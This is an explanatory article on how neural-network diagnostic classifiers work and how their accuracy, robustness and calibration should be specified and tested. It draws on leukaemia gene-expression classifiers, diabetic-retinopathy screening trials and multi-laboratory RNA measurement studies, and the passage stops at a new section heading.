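# Robustness and Reliability of Neural Network Classifiers in Clinical Diagnosis

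## How a neural network classifier reaches a diagnosis

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. In clinical diagnosis, the case is a patient's scan or sample and the classes are diagnoses, such as collapsed lung or no collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, or different types of leukaemia in a marrow sample. A neural network learns how to assign classes from examples instead of following a rule written by hand. Developers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure then changes the parameters until the calculation gives the right class for most of a set of patients whose diagnoses doctors already know. The method whose result is treated as the true diagnosis is called the reference standard. If it was wrong about some of the training patients, the network learns from those errors too.

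### Leukaemia types and gene expression

Acute leukaemia is a fast-growing cancer of the blood-forming cells in the bone marrow. Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) starts in the precursors of lymphocytes, and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) in the precursors of the other main line of blood cells. The diseased cells can look very similar under a microscope, but doctors treat the two with different drugs. In *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999), Golub, Slonim and colleagues listed the usual drugs as corticosteroids, vincristine, methotrexate and L-asparaginase for ALL, and daunorubicin with cytarabine for most AML. They wrote that the regimen for the wrong disease could still produce a remission, but that it markedly reduced the chance of cure and exposed the patient to needless toxicity. The regimens have since changed but still differ between the two diseases.

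In 1999, no single test settled the diagnosis. A haematopathologist, a specialist in diseased blood and marrow, combined the appearance of the cells, chemical stains, antibodies against surface molecules and a study of the chromosomes, each from a separate laboratory. According to *Putting the I in AML*, both international classifications of 2022 still require microscopy, surface markers, chromosome analysis and molecular data together for a diagnosis of AML. Doctors also divide each disease into molecular subtypes, each defined by a pattern of molecular measurements. For the B-cell precursor form of ALL, *IntegrateALL* counts 12 subtypes recognised by the World Health Organization and 22 by the International Consensus Classification. The reference standard for a subtype classifier therefore depends partly on which list a hospital follows.

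Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes but uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is its expression level. Lymphoid and myeloid cells use different genes, so expression levels can separate ALL from AML. Golub and colleagues found roughly 1,100 genes whose expression levels correlated with this distinction more strongly than expected by chance. Some of the most informative, such as CD33, encode surface proteins that laboratories already used to tell the two lineages apart.

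They measured expression with a microarray, a chip that carries many thousands of short DNA strands at known positions. Labelled genetic material from the sample sticks to the strands that match it, and a scanner measures how brightly each position glows. The chip had 7,129 probes for 6,817 genes, according to *Gene Features Selection for Three-Class Disease Classification*, which is why papers on the same data quote either number. RNA sequencing, a newer method, reads the letters of millions of RNA fragments and counts how many come from each gene, so it needs no list of probes in advance. A network trained on microarray brightness cannot simply take these counts as its input.

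### From the patient to a row of numbers

When a patient has symptoms of acute leukaemia, staff take a sample of marrow or blood, and errors can occur before the laboratory measures it. The tube may carry another patient's name, or the sample may be clotted or diluted by intravenous fluid. *When Numbers Lie*, a case report on a falsely low haemoglobin value, gives a longer list. *Evaluation of pre-analytical errors using six sigma metrics* reports that in an Indian hospital laboratory, 85.5% of all errors arose before measurement, 13% during it and 1.4% afterwards. The overall error rate was 0.7%, and the proportions may well differ for gene expression. A neural network cannot correct this kind of error. If staff swap two patients' tubes, the network may classify both samples correctly, but each patient still gets the other's result.

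Next the laboratory extracts and measures the RNA. Reagents, machines and handling all affect the measurements, and the systematic differences they cause are called batch effects. When Golub's group applied their classifier to 34 further samples, its results were less decisive for those from one laboratory that used a very different preparation protocol. They concluded that clinical use would need standard sample preparation.

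Normalisation then puts the raw numbers on a common scale, often with the formula (x − μ)/σ, where x is the reading, μ the gene's mean and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a gene has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A reading of 600 becomes 1.0. A scanner that reads 10% too high gives 660 for the same sample, which becomes 1.6, so the network receives a different input although nothing about the patient has changed. The mean and standard deviation are in effect part of the classifier, and a laboratory that recalculates them from its own patients changes the results even if it leaves the network alone.

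### Inside the network

The simplest common design, the feed-forward network, passes the normalised numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the hidden layers, those between input and output, the unit usually then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which replaces a negative y with zero and leaves any other value unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could separate classes only with straight boundaries.

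Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. For the inputs 3 and 2, the first hidden unit gives 0.33 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.39, and the other two give 1.96 and 1.03. All three are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 0.07 + 0.24 × 1.39 + 0.84 × 1.96 + 0.97 × 1.03, or 3.049. With the inputs swapped, the third unit gives −1.03, which ReLU turns into 0, and the output is 3.052. The network returns 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to compute roughly the larger of the two, though this is hard to see from the weights. Diagnostic networks are larger but present the same difficulty, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the parameters do not show which patients the network will get wrong.

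A classifier commonly has one output per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest output. In *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) studied a network of this kind with one hidden layer and 141 parameters. It classifies patients as having acute lymphoblastic leukemia (ALL) or acute myeloid leukemia (AML) from the expression levels of five genes. They trained it on the 38 samples in Golub and colleagues' first set, and it classified 94% of the other 34 correctly.

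Image classifiers are far larger. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. They reduced each image to 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Both networks were convolutional, meaning that each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image and all patches share the same weights. Each input of the leukaemia network is the activity of a known gene, which a laboratory can measure twice to see how far the readings differ, while a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Realistic changes such as blur or a brighter exposure also alter thousands of pixels together, so it is harder to specify which altered images a classifier should withstand.

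### From scores to a treatment decision

The network's outputs are scores with no fixed scale. Developers often convert them with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving positive values that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. A laboratory that reports any class above 0.5 would report the first class, while one that requires 0.8 would issue a no-call, meaning it deliberately reports no class.

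Golub and colleagues used a rule of this kind in a classifier that was not a neural network. The classifier added up weighted votes for ALL or AML from 50 genes and assigned a class only if the margin (the winning total minus the losing total, divided by the sum of both) exceeded 0.3. It classified 29 of the 34 new samples, all correctly, and left the other five uncertain.

Thresholds do not carry over from one classifier to another. In *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors*, a score of 0.75 is inconclusive from the brain tumour classifier Sturgeon but high from another, NanoDx. A strict threshold can also make a classifier look better than it would be in a clinic. *Putting the I in AML* describes an algorithm that predicts the type of acute leukaemia from routine blood tests, which researchers checked on 6,206 patients in 20 centres. They measured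 the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) was 0.94 with a cutoff that left between 71% and 93% of cases unclassified, and 0.84 without the cutoff. A score of 0.9 does not mean that a classifier is right nine times in ten unless someone has shown that it is well calibrated.

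Because the class with the highest score becomes the result, a network with two classes assigns one of them to every sample, even one from a patient who has neither disease. The laboratory therefore has to state which patients, samples and users the test is intended for. The haematologist then weighs the result against the other findings and chooses the drugs, which is harder if the report gives only "AML", without a score or an explanation of how the laboratory handles doubtful cases.

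### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is the share of test patients a classifier puts in the right class. The leukaemia network classified 32 of 34 patients correctly, an accuracy of 94%. Accuracy does not show which way the errors went, but sensitivity and specificity do. With AML as the positive result, sensitivity is the share of patients with AML that the classifier reports as AML, and specificity is the share of patients with ALL that it reports as ALL.

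A doctor who receives a report needs to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of AML reports that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of ALL reports that are right. Both depend on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have AML. ALL is more common in children and AML in adults, so the same report from the same classifier can be more likely to be right in one hospital than in another. The table uses a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each, invented prevalences, and 1,000 patients in each hospital.

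| | Children's hospital | Adult clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with AML | 200 | 800 |
| AML patients reported as AML | 190 | 760 |
| ALL patients reported as AML | 40 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 83% | 99% |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 83% |

In the children's hospital about one AML report in six is wrong, and in the adult clinic about one in 77.

None of these figures measures how a classifier performs when the inputs or the surroundings change, so high accuracy on a test set does not guarantee robustness or reliability. A classifier is robust if its output stays correct or unchanged when the input varies within stated limits. Its reliability is how consistently it gives correct results across the patients, laboratories and conditions of its intended use.

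One of Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, a DenseNet-121, reached an AUC of 0.935 for pneumothorax on images from the dataset it was developed on and 0.810 on images from another hospital system. The first figure is probably too high, because it came from only 202 images that were also used to choose the final version of the network. The two sets of labels also came from different sources, which may explain part of the drop. Still, heat maps of the image regions behind each output suggest a real fault. The upper right lung dominated in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all eight confident false alarms. The network may have learned where a collapsed lung usually appeared in its training images, which would do little harm to its performance on images from the same dataset.

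That comparison did not test robustness, since nobody altered the images within set limits. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested the robustness of ResNet-18, another standard image network, on microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. It classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. They then estimated the probability that its answer is still right after a random change of a given kind and limited size. The probability was 62.84% for one direction of brightness change and 40.20% for motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on unaltered images but not consistently more robust. The classifier would also be unreliable at a hospital whose microscope images varied this much, though the experiment did not include a second hospital.

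Robustness alone does not make a classifier reliable. A program that reported acute lymphoblastic leukemia for every patient would give the same answer whatever its input, but it would be wrong about everyone with acute myeloid leukemia.

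## Setting numerical requirements from the clinical decision

Whether 94% accuracy is good enough for a leukaemia classifier depends on what happens to the 6% of patients it misclassifies. Developers should decide what is good enough before they test, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever result they got. They first write down what the test is for and the harm each kind of error can do, then set the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity for each class. Finally, they set limits for repeatability, calibration and no-calls based on the same harms.

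### Intended use and harm

Manufacturers of medical devices commonly do this work under ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but ISO leaves the levels to them, so a company can fully comply with the standard and still choose a limit that doctors find too lax.

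Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind ISO 14971, describes a six-step process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Manufacturers write a plan, assess the risks, reduce them where necessary, judge the overall remaining risk, review the work before sale and keep collecting information afterwards. The criteria for acceptable risk belong in the plan, which makes it harder to change them to suit the results.

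Risk assessment starts from the intended use, which covers the disease, the patients, the users and their surroundings, and how the device works. For the leukaemia network, the intended use might be to distinguish ALL from AML in patients with newly diagnosed acute leukaemia, using a marrow sample taken before treatment and measured on one specified microarray, for a haematologist who also has the other laboratory findings. This would exclude patients in relapse and samples measured by RNA sequencing, for example.

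The developers then list how each wrong output would affect a patient in that use. If the network reports AML as ALL, or the reverse, the patient may get the wrong drugs and have a lower chance of a cure. A patient with neither disease may get unnecessary chemotherapy. A no-call delays the diagnosis, which matters in a fast-growing cancer.

In other tests, the harms from missed cases and false alarms differ more in kind. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device* (Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluated TriVerity, which estimates the likelihood of a bacterial infection from the activity of 29 genes, using logistic regression, a simpler method than a neural network. A patient whose infection is missed may develop sepsis and die, while a false alarm exposes the patient to the side effects of needless antibiotics and adds a little to antibiotic resistance.

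### Minimum sensitivity and specificity

The developers can do little about the severity of a wrong leukaemia treatment, so they have to limit its probability. With AML as the positive result, the share of tested patients who have AML but start treatment for ALL is:

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × share of errors that nobody catches

Suppose a hospital accepts at most one such patient per 1,000 tested. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest sensitivity that meets this limit. The table uses the AML prevalences from the earlier two-hospital example and an invented figure for how often the other laboratory tests expose the error.

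| | Children's hospital (20% AML) | Adult clinic (80% AML) |
|---|---|---|
| Other tests catch 9 errors in 10 | 95% | 98.75% |
| Nobody checks the result | 99.5% | 99.875% |

If the hospital sets the same limit for patients with ALL who start AML treatment, the minimum specificities are the same figures with the two columns swapped. A classifier that only assists a haematologist can make ten times as many errors as one that works alone, provided that the haematologist catches nine in ten of them, and that catch rate needs its own evidence.

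This limit protects patients as a group, but the doctor has to act on one report. The relevant figure for a single AML report is its positive predictive value, which falls quickly as the class becomes rarer. With 95% sensitivity and specificity, a class that includes 10% of patients produces 95 correct and 45 false reports per 1,000 patients, so about 68% of the reports are correct. If the class includes only 2% of patients, there are 19 correct and 49 false reports, and the share drops to 28%.

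The calculation can also start from the clinical requirement. If doctors want 90% of positive reports to be right and sensitivity stays at 95%, specificity has to reach about 98.8% at a prevalence of 10% and 99.8% at 2%. Many molecular subtypes of leukaemia are rare, so a single specificity target that suits the common subtypes would be too low for the rare ones.

### Repeatability, calibration and no-calls

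If a laboratory measures the same sample twice and gets two different classes, at least one of the results is wrong. A classifier whose repeat runs disagree for 4% of samples therefore has an average error rate of at least 2%. Keeping errors below 1% requires disagreement below 2%, but meeting this limit does not guarantee it, because two runs can also agree on the wrong class. The test samples should include borderline cases, because a patient whose scores are far from the decision boundary will get the same class almost every time.

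Calibration matters when doctors act on the score as well as the class. Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who does not have it does harm H. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease, p, satisfies p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H/(H + B). Liesenfeld and colleagues cite a survey in which 153 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with suspected sepsis. On average, the clinicians would start antibiotics at a 69% probability of infection, but at 55% if the patient was very ill and at 84% if the illness was mild. A threshold of 69% implies that H is about twice B, which seems odd for an infection that can kill. Perhaps the clinicians expected to be able to start treatment later if the patient got worse.

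A classifier that overstates probabilities by 10 points would lead those clinicians to treat patients whose real probability was 59%. Calibration error should be kept small enough that it rarely moves a patient across the threshold, but checking a tight limit requires many patients. If 100 reports each give a probability of 90% and 90 of them are correct, the true accuracy of such reports could still be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

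The probability of infection after a test also depends on what the doctor knew before it. TriVerity's highest score band has a likelihood ratio of 8.04, so a result in that band multiplies the odds of infection by 8.04. For a patient with a 30% probability before the test, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.4, a probability of 78%, at which the average clinician in the survey would treat. For a patient who started at 10%, the same result raises the probability to only 47%.

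Developers need to set a maximum share of no-calls for each class, or they could meet an accuracy target by declining the difficult samples. They also have to specify what happens to patients who get a no-call, such as a repeat sample or the standard laboratory work-up, and count any who are harmed while waiting. Of the patients whose infection status reviewers could settle, 18.7% fell into TriVerity's middle band for bacterial infection, where the result neither confirms nor rules it out.

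### How many patients a test needs

A minimum of 99% is of little use unless the test includes enough patients to show that the classifier meets it. If a classifier is wrong with probability p for each patient, independently of the others, the chance that it gets n patients in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 patients, where it is 4.95%. Developers who test 299 patients and find no errors can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, at least 95% of such tests would find an error.

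The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of patients. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. With no errors among 100 patients, the error rate could still be 3%. Golub and colleagues' classifier was right for all 29 new patients it classified, so the upper limit on its error rate is about 10%.

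A single error raises the requirement from 299 patients to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. Developers have to decide beforehand how many errors they will allow, because adding patients until the test passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level. They also need a classifier whose true error rate is well below the limit, since one with a rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 patients without an error only 22% of the time.

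A 95% confidence interval is the usual summary for a classifier that has made some errors. The leukaemia network was right for 32 of 34 patients, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it were 80.3%, only 2.5% of such tests would give 32 or more correct results, and if it were 99.3%, only 2.5% would give 32 or fewer. The intervals for sensitivity and specificity are wider still, because only some of the 34 patients had each disease. Even if all 34 results had been correct, the true error rate could still have been 8%. Demonstrating a sensitivity of at least 98.75%, the minimum for the adult clinic above, would take about 240 patients with AML and no mistakes.

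These numbers apply to each class separately. To show an error rate below 1% for each of the 22 subtypes in the International Consensus Classification, developers would need at least 6,578 patients, even if every subtype were equally common. The calculation also assumes that the patients are independent and resemble those the classifier will be used on, so ten samples from one patient do not count as ten cases, and 299 patients from one hospital provide little evidence about the error rate at another.

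### Trials with thresholds fixed beforehand

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). The trial was the main evidence for the system's authorisation in the United States. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in four photographs of the eyes. Neural networks detect most of the typical lesions, and a separately trained algorithm combines the findings into one result that no doctor has to check. The trial's positive class was patients with retinopathy beyond the mild stage, including swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

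The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commented on its design. A contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end. Staff at ten primary care practices, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and three expert readers at a separate centre graded them by majority vote.

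Abràmoff and colleagues would count the trial as a success only if it ruled out both a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. They calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it, assuming a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 82.5%. They based these assumed values on expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and did not present a calculation of harm. They called sensitivity a safety criterion because the system's main task is to find people who need a specialist's examination, yet they set a lower minimum for sensitivity than for specificity.

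Of 900 participants, 819 had usable results from both the system and the readers, and 198 of those had the disease. Sensitivity was 87.2% (interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (interval 88.3% to 92.7%), both well above their required minimums. The article also states that sensitivity exceeded 85%, which is true of the estimate, but the interval includes values below 85%.

Patients without usable results could have changed the estimated sensitivity. Forty of them lacked a complete grading from the readers, and Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about every one. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and its lower limit of 76.7% was still above the floor. The system rejected the photographs of another 33 patients as too poor to use, and ten of these patients had the disease. If those ten count as missed, the system found 173 of the 208 patients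 with the disease, or 83%.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to the stricter reference standard, the newly trained photographers and the enrolment of ordinary patients as they arrived. Developers who set a minimum sensitivity from laboratory results should expect a similar drop in practice.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, a newer system for the same task that needs only one photograph per eye. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker. The trials had higher goals, at 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

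| Trial | Sensitivity to exceed | Sensitivity found | Specificity to exceed | Specificity found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 75% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| AEYE-1, desktop camera | 82% | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 87% | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |
| AEYE-2, handheld camera | 82% | 92% (79–97) | 87% | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-3, handheld camera | 82% | 93% (80–97) | 87% | 89% (85–92) |

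All the estimates exceed their goals, but AEYE-1 is the only trial whose lower confidence limits exceed them for both measures. AEYE-2 does not independently confirm AEYE-1, because its 317 participants came from that trial. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that their system is more sensitive than IDx-DR, but the AEYE-1 interval includes IDx-DR's 87.2%. The AEYE-1 percentages are consistent with 53 detections among 57 patients with the disease, while the IDx-DR trial had 198 such patients. In AEYE-1, 12.3% of participants had the disease and 60% of positive results were correct, so four in ten patients referred to a specialist did not need the referral.

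In a repeatability test of 22 people photographed with the desktop camera, results agreed 98.5% of the time for the same operator and 97.7% between operators. With the handheld camera and 21 people, agreement between operators was 95.1%. Each person contributed about 12 of the 264 desktop or 250 handheld results, so these percentages rest on much less evidence than the same number of independent results would provide.

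### Who sets the acceptable error rate

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable. According to Van Vroonhoven, the company's top management sets the policy for these decisions and has to take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. ISO acknowledges that these people can value the same risk differently, and its standard does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular procedure. A hospital or a doctor can therefore refuse a device whose risks the manufacturer found acceptable.

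*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of radiology department staff at a Copenhagen hospital, prompted by an algorithm for knee osteoarthritis that misclassified the first patient on the day the hospital began using it. On average, the 44 respondents would accept an error rate of 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI. They were surveyed at one morning meeting and included secretaries, so the exact numbers mean little. But the algorithm's error rate in an earlier study had been 13%, and human readers had disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knees. The algorithm would have exceeded the staff's limit for AI while performing about as well as the people it was meant to relieve.

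*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* surveyed patients and found that they gave most weight to the error rate and to whether the result was checked, and little to whether a human or an AI made the decision.

Comparing a classifier with current practice avoids choosing a fixed number and can make the requirement looser or stricter. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale as the IDx-DR trial, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. A minimum sensitivity of 95% would have kept IDx-DR out of clinics where the alternative was often no examination. For bleeding in the brain, the comparison makes the requirement stricter. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports a sensitivity of 95.9%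 for AI services, which would pass a 95% minimum, but radiologists who could see the AI results reached 98.9%. The AI services alone raised one false alarm in 9 scans, compared with one in 577 for the radiologists.

Randomised trials can directly compare AI-supported screening with usual practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the last screening found nothing. AI support would pass if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of these cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence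 interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just under the permitted 1.20, so AI support would have failed with a margin of 15%.

Someone still has to choose that margin, and a comparison with poor practice sets a low standard. Practice also differs between hospitals. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that the AI and the doctors may be wrong about different patients even when their error rates are equal. A classifier that misses cases any doctor would recognise may do more harm than doctors with the same error rate. It seems best to require both a fixed minimum performance, based on the harm that errors cause, and a result no worse than current care. For acute leukaemia, current care combines several laboratory tests, so a classifier intended to replace them would have to match their combined result. One intended for clinics that lack some of these tests could start from a lower standard,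 but its statement of intended use would have to specify such clinics.

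## Measuring variation in gene-expression inputs and subtype labels

Gene-expression readings vary even when a patient's disease has not changed. Developers measure this variation by testing the same material many times, and they need this measurement to specify which input changes a classifier must tolerate. The labels also vary, because two accepted methods can assign the same tumour to different molecular subtypes. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer, where doctors routinely use gene-expression tests.

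### What changes a reading

RNA starts to break down soon after a sample leaves the patient, and formalin, the usual preservative for tumour tissue, leaves it in short pieces. Some genes lose more signal than others, so laboratories check the RNA before measuring it. *Analytical validation of the PAM50-based Prosigna Breast Cancer Prognostic Gene Signature Assay* (Nielsen, Wallden and colleagues, 2014) describes the checks for Prosigna, the commercial version of the PAM50 classifier. Prosigna uses the activity of 50 genes to assign breast tumours to subtypes and score the risk that the cancer will return. The sample must contain at least 12.5 nanograms of RNA per microlitre, and the software withholds the result if any quality check fails.

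Samples also contain healthy cells, in varying proportions. If a gene reads 1,000 in leukaemia cells and 100 in healthy marrow cells, marrow with 90% leukaemia cells gives a reading of 910 and marrow with 40% gives 460, although the leukaemia is the same. For Prosigna, a pathologist marks the tumour on a stained slide and staff remove the tissue around it. Nielsen and colleagues found that results were stable as long as non-tumour tissue covered less than 70% of the area.

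The sampling site also affects the subtype label. *Reproducibility and intratumoral heterogeneity of the PAM50 breast cancer assay* reports that 144 repeat assays on the same RNA gave the same subtype 90% of the time. When the RNA came from different parts of one tumour, agreement fell to 76%, though that figure comes from only 40 comparisons.

Reagents differ slightly between manufactured lots. *Next-generation digital polymerase chain reaction assay for BCR::ABL1 in chronic myeloid leukemia* describes a test that measures the RNA of one abnormal leukaemia gene. Changing the reagent lot produced variation of up to 2.76% of the mean, compared with 0.20% for the instrument and 0.31% for the operator.

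Switching the measuring method has a larger effect. Even two laboratories that both use RNA sequencing can prepare their samples differently. Most RNA in a cell belongs to its protein-building ribosomes and doesn't show which genes are active, so some laboratories select the useful RNA by a chemical tail that most of it carries, while others remove the ribosomal RNA and sequence the rest. In a comparison of 42 laboratories, a median of 84.5% of reads fell on the protein-coding and other annotated parts of genes with the first method and 46.3% with the second, so the same sample gives different counts.

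### Studies across many laboratories

That comparison belongs to a line of work that began with the FDA-led MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project. According to *Impact of RNA-seq data analysis algorithms on gene expression estimation*, the project's first phase tested microarray platforms and its second tested more than 30,000 ways of analysing microarray data. The third phase, SEQC, studied RNA sequencing and had over 180 participants from 73 organisations, according to *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies*.

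All participants measured the same two reference samples, one made from ten cancer cell lines and the other from the brains of 23 donors. *Impact of gene annotation choice on the quantification of RNA-seq data* describes two further samples, made by mixing these in the ratios 3:1 and 1:3. The expected values for the mixtures can be calculated from the original samples, so a gene measured at 100 in the first sample and 20 in the second should measure about 80 in the 3:1 mixture. Ratios between samples were reproducible across sites when laboratories processed the data properly.

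However, the two MAQC samples, cancer cells and brain tissue, are easy to tell apart. In *Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data*, Yu, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that about 16,500 genes differed between them, compared with averages of 884 to 4,980 in four classification problems with real tissue, such as separating breast cancer subtypes. They therefore made four new reference samples, the Quartet, from blood-cell lines of a Chinese couple and their identical twin daughters. These samples differ from one another in about 2,160 genes, which makes them a more realistic test.

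Yu and colleagues collected 21 batches of Quartet data from eight laboratories. Within a batch, the readings of two different family members had a median correlation of 0.938. The median was lower for the same person's RNA measured in two different batches, at between 0.814 and 0.927, depending on whether the batches differed in date, laboratory, equipment or preparation. A neural network classifier trained on pooled readings of this kind could therefore learn to distinguish between laboratories.

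Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, sent Quartet and MAQC samples to 45 laboratories, each of which processed 24 tubes with its own methods. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the differences between samples with the differences between repeats of one sample, and is 0 when the two are equal. The ratio averaged 33.0 for the MAQC samples and 19.8 for the Quartet samples, and the Quartet results ranged from 0.3 to 37.6. When the researchers added mixtures of two Quartet samples, the ratio fell below 12, the cutoff for acceptable quality, at 17 of the 45 laboratories.

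To find the causes, the researchers took the 42 laboratories that had supplied complete raw data, excluded 16 for poor quality, and reprocessed the rest with identical software. Laboratory methods still accounted for 85.1% of the variation among the Quartet samples, and real differences between the donors for 5.8%. Among the MAQC samples, laboratory methods accounted for 38.2% and real differences between the samples for 61.2%. In a second experiment, the researchers ran good-quality data from 13 laboratories through different software. The choice of software accounted for 75.1% of the variation among the Quartet samples, and the normalisation method had the largest effect.

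These percentages cover all measured genes, but a classifier uses only a selected few. ALL and AML also probably differ from each other more than members of one family do. The 16 excluded laboratories are a stronger reason for concern. They had used a variety of methods, so the problem seems to have been how well people carried out the work, which a classifier's maker cannot fix by prescribing a protocol.

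### Normalising against other patients

When gene expression is normalised with a mean and standard deviation, each tumour's value depends on the group of patients used to calculate them. For example, a breast tumour might have an expression value of 10, on a logarithmic scale, for the oestrogen receptor gene. In a group with all kinds of breast cancer and an average of 8, the tumour is 2 above average. In a trial that admits only patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer, the average might be 10.5, so the same tumour is 0.5 below average. A classifier that relies on this gene may then assign the tumour a different subtype because of who else was in the trial.

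PAM50 has this weakness. It centres each gene on the group, compares the tumour with a typical profile for each of five subtypes (luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like), and assigns the closest one. Cheang, Rimawi and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of cross-platform gene-expression, computational methods on breast cancer subtyping*, applied it to 455 tumours from the PALOMA-2 drug trial, which enrolled only patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer. These tumours are mostly luminal, but PAM50 spread them about equally over the five subtypes. After the researchers corrected for the make-up of the group, about three quarters were luminal.

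A hospital laboratory that tests one patient at a time cannot centre gene-expression readings on a group. One solution is to compare genes within the same sample. If a scanner reads everything 10% too high, readings of 600 and 300 become 660 and 330, but their ratio is still 2. Classifiers that don't need samples from other patients are called single-sample classifiers. AIMS, an early one for breast cancer, uses 151 genes and applies 100 rules, each based on which of two genes is more active.

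*An Improved, Assay Platform Agnostic, Absolute Single Sample Breast Cancer Subtype Classifier* (Seo, Paik and Kim, 2020) describes MiniABS, a classifier that uses only 11 genes. It passes the 55 expression ratios between pairs of these genes to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On 5,816 tumours from ten studies, its agreement with the PAM50 subtype averaged 86.5%, excluding the normal-like class. In the largest study, with 3,409 tumours, agreement was 76.7%, and MiniABS classified 404 of the 767 luminal B tumours as luminal A.

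Gene ratios remove only the errors that two genes share. If a new platform detects one of the genes twice as efficiently, the ratio doubles for every patient. Ratios also combine the random errors of both genes, so if each gene has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio's error has a standard deviation of 0.28.

The other solution is to measure a reference sample in every batch and divide each gene's reading by its reading in the reference. This also removes errors specific to one gene, provided that they affect the patient and reference samples equally. When Yu and colleagues pooled batches, the signal-to-noise ratio was below 5 without correction and between 18 and 22 after they divided by one of the twins' samples. However, the laboratory has to run the reference every time, and an error in the reference shifts the readings of every patient in the batch. Even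 after this correction, developers still need to test the classifier on whole batches left out of training.

### DeepCC and its successors

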